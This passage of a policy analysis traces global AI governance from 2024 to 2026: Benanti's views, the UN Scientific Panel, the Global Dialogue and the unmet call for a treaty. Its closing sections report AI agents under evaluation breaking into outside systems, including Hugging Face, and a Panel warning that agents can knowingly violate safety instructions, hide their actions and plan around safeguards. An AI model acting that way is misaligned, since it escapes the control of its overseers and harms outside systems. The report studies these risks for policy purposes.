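Benanti answered the complaint that rules slow innovation by pointing to the highway code. He said it had not stopped the car industry. It had forced manufacturers to build safer vehicles, cut deaths sharply and made self-driving cars possible, since no country would allow them on public roads without credible rules. The comparison is helpful but a little loose. Speed limits restrain drivers, and what manufacturers built changed largely because of separate vehicle safety standards. Traffic police can also stop a car on the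 spot, while AI companies may be out of reach in another country, as Benanti had warned in 2024.

He conceded the second objection, that compliance is expensive, but argued that a lack of rules also does harm. Someone still suffers if a bank's opaque system wrongly refuses a loan. Without rules, he argued, the harm falls on workers who lose their skilled jobs to automation, citizens whom companies profile without consent, and democracies that disinformation has weakened. He described not regulating as a choice to put the burden on people without power. This is a good argument against having no rules at all, but it does not show that any particular rule is worth the expense, and he gave no figures.

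The article also bears on algorethics, because Benanti quoted with approval the encyclical's claim that a more moral AI is no use "if this morality is decided by a few". In 2018 he had wanted to make moral value calculable for machines. A bank could do that faithfully and still decide privately how uncertain an estimate must be before a loan officer looks at the file. In 2026 he objected that such systems distribute opportunities by criteria the public never negotiated and cannot control. Law gives the public a way to set those criteria, but engineers would still have to translate them into code.

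In Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, an interview from the same period, Benanti said that algorithmic decisions affecting communities should be subject to "real forms of democratic control". He added that every year without adequate governance makes inequalities of power harder to correct. According to Kathpress, he told the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag in September that the problem was how people regulate technology, not the technology itself, and that the shift in power had completely overwhelmed democratic institutions. He did not ask for a world treaty or an international agency in any of these statements.

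### What the Holy See said in 2026

Meanwhile, the Holy See itself was asking for international action. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) reports that Leo had joined the discussion around the Rome appeal and reaffirmed Francis's support for a single agreement on AI. According to Benanti's article, the encyclical warns that without adequate legal frameworks, technocratic logic alone will govern change, and that small, influential groups can sway democratic processes and the economy to their own advantage. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, that the encyclical also upholds the essential role of multilateralism.

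In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) found it refreshing that the Pope had weighed in, but thought that society must move beyond moral exhortation to concrete policies, such as antitrust enforcement and the regulation of autonomous weapons. Acemoglu had signed the superintelligence statement along with Benanti.

In September Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called for international cooperation on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*. Such cooperation can take the form of a scientific panel or a policy dialogue, without an overseer that can punish companies.

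There is no good evidence that Benanti helped write the encyclical. He told Decode39 only that he had contributed to the years of work at the Holy See that led up to it. The encyclical and the Rome appeal both defend human dignity and object to the concentration of power over AI, but these concerns are common well beyond the Vatican, and Leo has many advisers. Giovanni Tridente, in SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), even noticed that the encyclical's subtitle shifts the emphasis from making algorithms ethical to understanding and protecting human beings.

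### Did Benanti change his mind?

Benanti seems to have treated principles and law as complements throughout this period. In spring 2024 he praised the Council of Europe's convention for being binding. That spring he also told Fortune Italia that principles that companies and governments both accept can make dialogue between them easier. Two years later, he described the Rome Call to Decode39 as the first step on a path that also led to Vatican City's own AI guidelines, which took effect in 2025 and bind its administration.

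Benanti's position on superintelligence partly changed. When Pisa asked him in 2023 about artificial general intelligence, AI that might surpass human beings, he called it a subject for fortune tellers, but he also said people should already be asking how much room future AI would have to act outside human control. Less than two years later, he had signed two demands to stop anyone from building such systems until they were safe. He does not seem to have explained the change. Faster progress in AI may have made the question more urgent for him, or colleagues like Bengio and Russell may have persuaded him.

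There is least evidence of Benanti's own view on the overseer, which he has called for only jointly with others. He may have wanted one all along but found too little support for it on the Advisory Body, or he may have thought the UN report was about right in 2024 and become more worried afterwards. His silence about the report could also reflect his view that experts should set out the options and leave the decision to politicians.

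## What governments adopted from the report (September 2024 to December 2026)

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact is not legally binding. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of that month's UN summit. Governments had no time to negotiate over the final report, but the Advisory Body's members had presented their main ideas in December 2023, and the Compact contains traces of most of them.

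Governments committed firmly to two of the ideas, a scientific panel within the UN and a global dialogue that would meet "in the margins" of existing UN conferences. On most other points they asked others to act. They called on standards bodies to work together, and asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in poorer countries and a plan for a new digital office. They also asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data. The chapter on AI contains no treaty or red lines.

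### What the two new bodies can do

Governments took another eleven months to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. On 26 August 2025, they adopted the rules without a vote in a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Scientific Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together once a year for up to two days.

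The Scientific Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that nobody has a reliable way to control AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own), but it can't recommend banning them. The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research. The resolution gives neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue the power to demand a company's records, test a model or visit a laboratory.

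The Global Dialogue cannot create obligations either. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes it as "not a regulatory or enforcement body". The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 they will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, for use in a review of the Compact. States could later negotiate a separate treaty based on a common understanding, but it would bind only those that ratified it.

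The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. This excludes autonomous weapons, the subject of the Advisory Body's clearest demand for a binding norm. The Advisory Body wanted governments to use the dialogue to tell one another about serious incidents, but the resolution does not mention incidents.

### The American objection

Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly voted on them in February 2026. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

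The United States had requested the vote. Its representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a large state-owned bank. The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

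The complaint about regulation does not fit the resolution, which gives the Panel no power to regulate anyone. The Americans had also let that resolution pass six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that they did force a vote that day on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The Americans may have worried less about the Panel's formal powers than about what other governments would do with its findings.

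### The first assessment

The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs in March 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a comprehensive one for 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It saw no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cited growing evidence that some already break them. The panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

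The Panel also looked at the kind of work Benanti does, counting dozens of instruments that try to embed ethics and human rights in AI systems. It found them fragmented and rarely checked for their real-world effect, and the Rome Call has the same weakness.

The report contains no policy recommendations. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs left them out because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Ten months earlier, Bengio had helped draft the Rome appeal, which demanded a binding treaty. As co-chair of the Panel, he cannot put that demand in its reports.

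The Panel has no powers and depends heavily on its reputation, which came under attack almost at once. The General Assembly told the UN to support the Panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary donations. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not exclude people who have them. Any government that dislikes the Panel's findings can easily dismiss them by citing the reported conflicts, even though these don't make the findings wrong.

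### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue was a change for the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives the Advisory Body examined in 2024. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

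In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A government whose hospitals cannot afford computing power has good reason to care more about access than about a hypothetical superintelligence, so officials are not simply neglecting danger. But the difference does suggest that many of the states whose votes a treaty would need care more about capacity-building than about safety.

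UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of emerging agreement reported by the co-chairs. The first is that AI offers benefits that governments must weigh against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who gains from AI. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. Few people would object to these points, which do not include a treaty or red lines.

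### The seven recommendations in December 2026

Governments adopted two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations more or less as written, and three in weaker form. The other two remained proposals.

| Recommendation | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted | 40 experts, annual reports and extra briefs, for non-military AI only |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted in weaker form | One meeting a year instead of two, with no provision for sharing incidents |
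| Standards exchange | Not adopted | A request in the Compact that standards bodies collaborate |
| Capacity development network | Adopted in weaker form | A network for sharing expertise, for which more than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund | Not adopted | A target of $3 billion and a list of ways to raise it |
| Data framework | Adopted in weaker form | A working group on data governance in general |
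| AI office | Adopted | A UN office for all digital technologies, which also handles AI |

The team of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 1 January 2025. UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists following up the Compact's decisions on AI among the office's main tasks. The office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Whether governments adopted the proposal for an AI office is debatable, because ODET does most of what the Advisory Body wanted from one, but AI is only part of its work.

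Adoption of the data framework is more doubtful. The working group has 27 state members and 27 others. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, announced that the group would hold its sixth meeting in June 2026 to prepare a progress report. The group covers all kinds of data and may never get to the model contracts that the Advisory Body wanted for AI training data.

The fund has made the least progress relative to the effort spent on it. Guterres's $3 billion target would pay for three to eight and a half years of AI capacity building, by the Advisory Body's estimate. He had already published a report on voluntary financing options such as development bonds and debt forgiveness, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In July 2026 he was still promising recommendations soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's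 *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

### Science first, or a treaty now?

Defenders of this result argue that governments need shared facts and a habit of talking before they can write a treaty. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued for the Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that climate change and biodiversity show how scientific advice can lead to collective action if scientists find it credible and governments find it acceptable. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a step-by-step roadmap in which the Global Dialogue would first identify priorities.

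The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, goes much further, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for AI and means of enforcing them.

That demand is about to fail, because by early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement and showed no sign of negotiating one. The next Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, four months after the deadline. The timetable was always very tight, since the letter allowed fifteen months for work that the Advisory Body had expected to take more than three years.

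But an unrealistic deadline does not justify waiting. In climate policy, the usual precedent, governments created a scientific panel in 1988 and agreed on a framework convention in 1992, but did not accept binding limits on emissions until 1997, and then only for richer countries. If an AI treaty took four years, as the framework convention did, it would arrive in about 2030. The Panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend held, the length would double seven to twelve times in those four years. The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence governments need may arrive too late for them to use.

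A treaty could also adapt as the science develops. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one that would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine each model and its developer's security, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Governments could agree on the inspectors first and adjust the computing threshold as the Panel published its reports.

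The bigger obstacle is political. The United States told the General Assembly that the subject was none of the UN's business, so more evidence from the Panel won't resolve its objection. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, had by July agreed to establish. Even the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

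The two new bodies may also have little time to show results. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Global Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting unless governments renew it.

### Have the thresholds for an agency been reached?

The Advisory Body suggested that governments might start work on a global enforcement mechanism if uncontrollable AI became a prospect, if someone deployed untraceable systems, or if signs of superintelligence appeared.

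AI agents entered outside computer systems during tests in 2026, as the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) and the AI company Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The Scientific Panel's first brief was about one such case, in which agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

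The brief supports counting this as a step towards uncontainable AI. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of a system that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said that all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel's members doubted that today's safeguards would work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

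However, people did stop the agents. The Panel's default explanation was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is a fixable mistake. An agent that gets out through a badly configured network might stay inside a better configured one. The Panel defined loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt a system that acts by itself, and it did not predict a severe case.

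The incident therefore doesn't show that the AI systems of 2026 are uncontainable. But the Advisory Body asked only whether uncontainable systems were in prospect, and the Panel's doubts about future safeguards meet that test on any ordinary reading of "prospect". A government could still object that a prospect must be near or likely to count, and the final report has no definition that rules this out.

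The evidence on the other two thresholds is weaker. The Hugging Face case did not involve an untraceable system, since investigators traced the agents to a named company. The Panel's July report describes expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science, but also poor reliability and difficulty with complex projects. The Panel's members warned that any assessment would need revision because the field is changing so quickly. The Advisory Body never specified which abilities would count as a sign of superintelligence.

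The Advisory Body's own standard already gives governments a reason to start work on enforcement. The Panel nearly said so when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend an agency.
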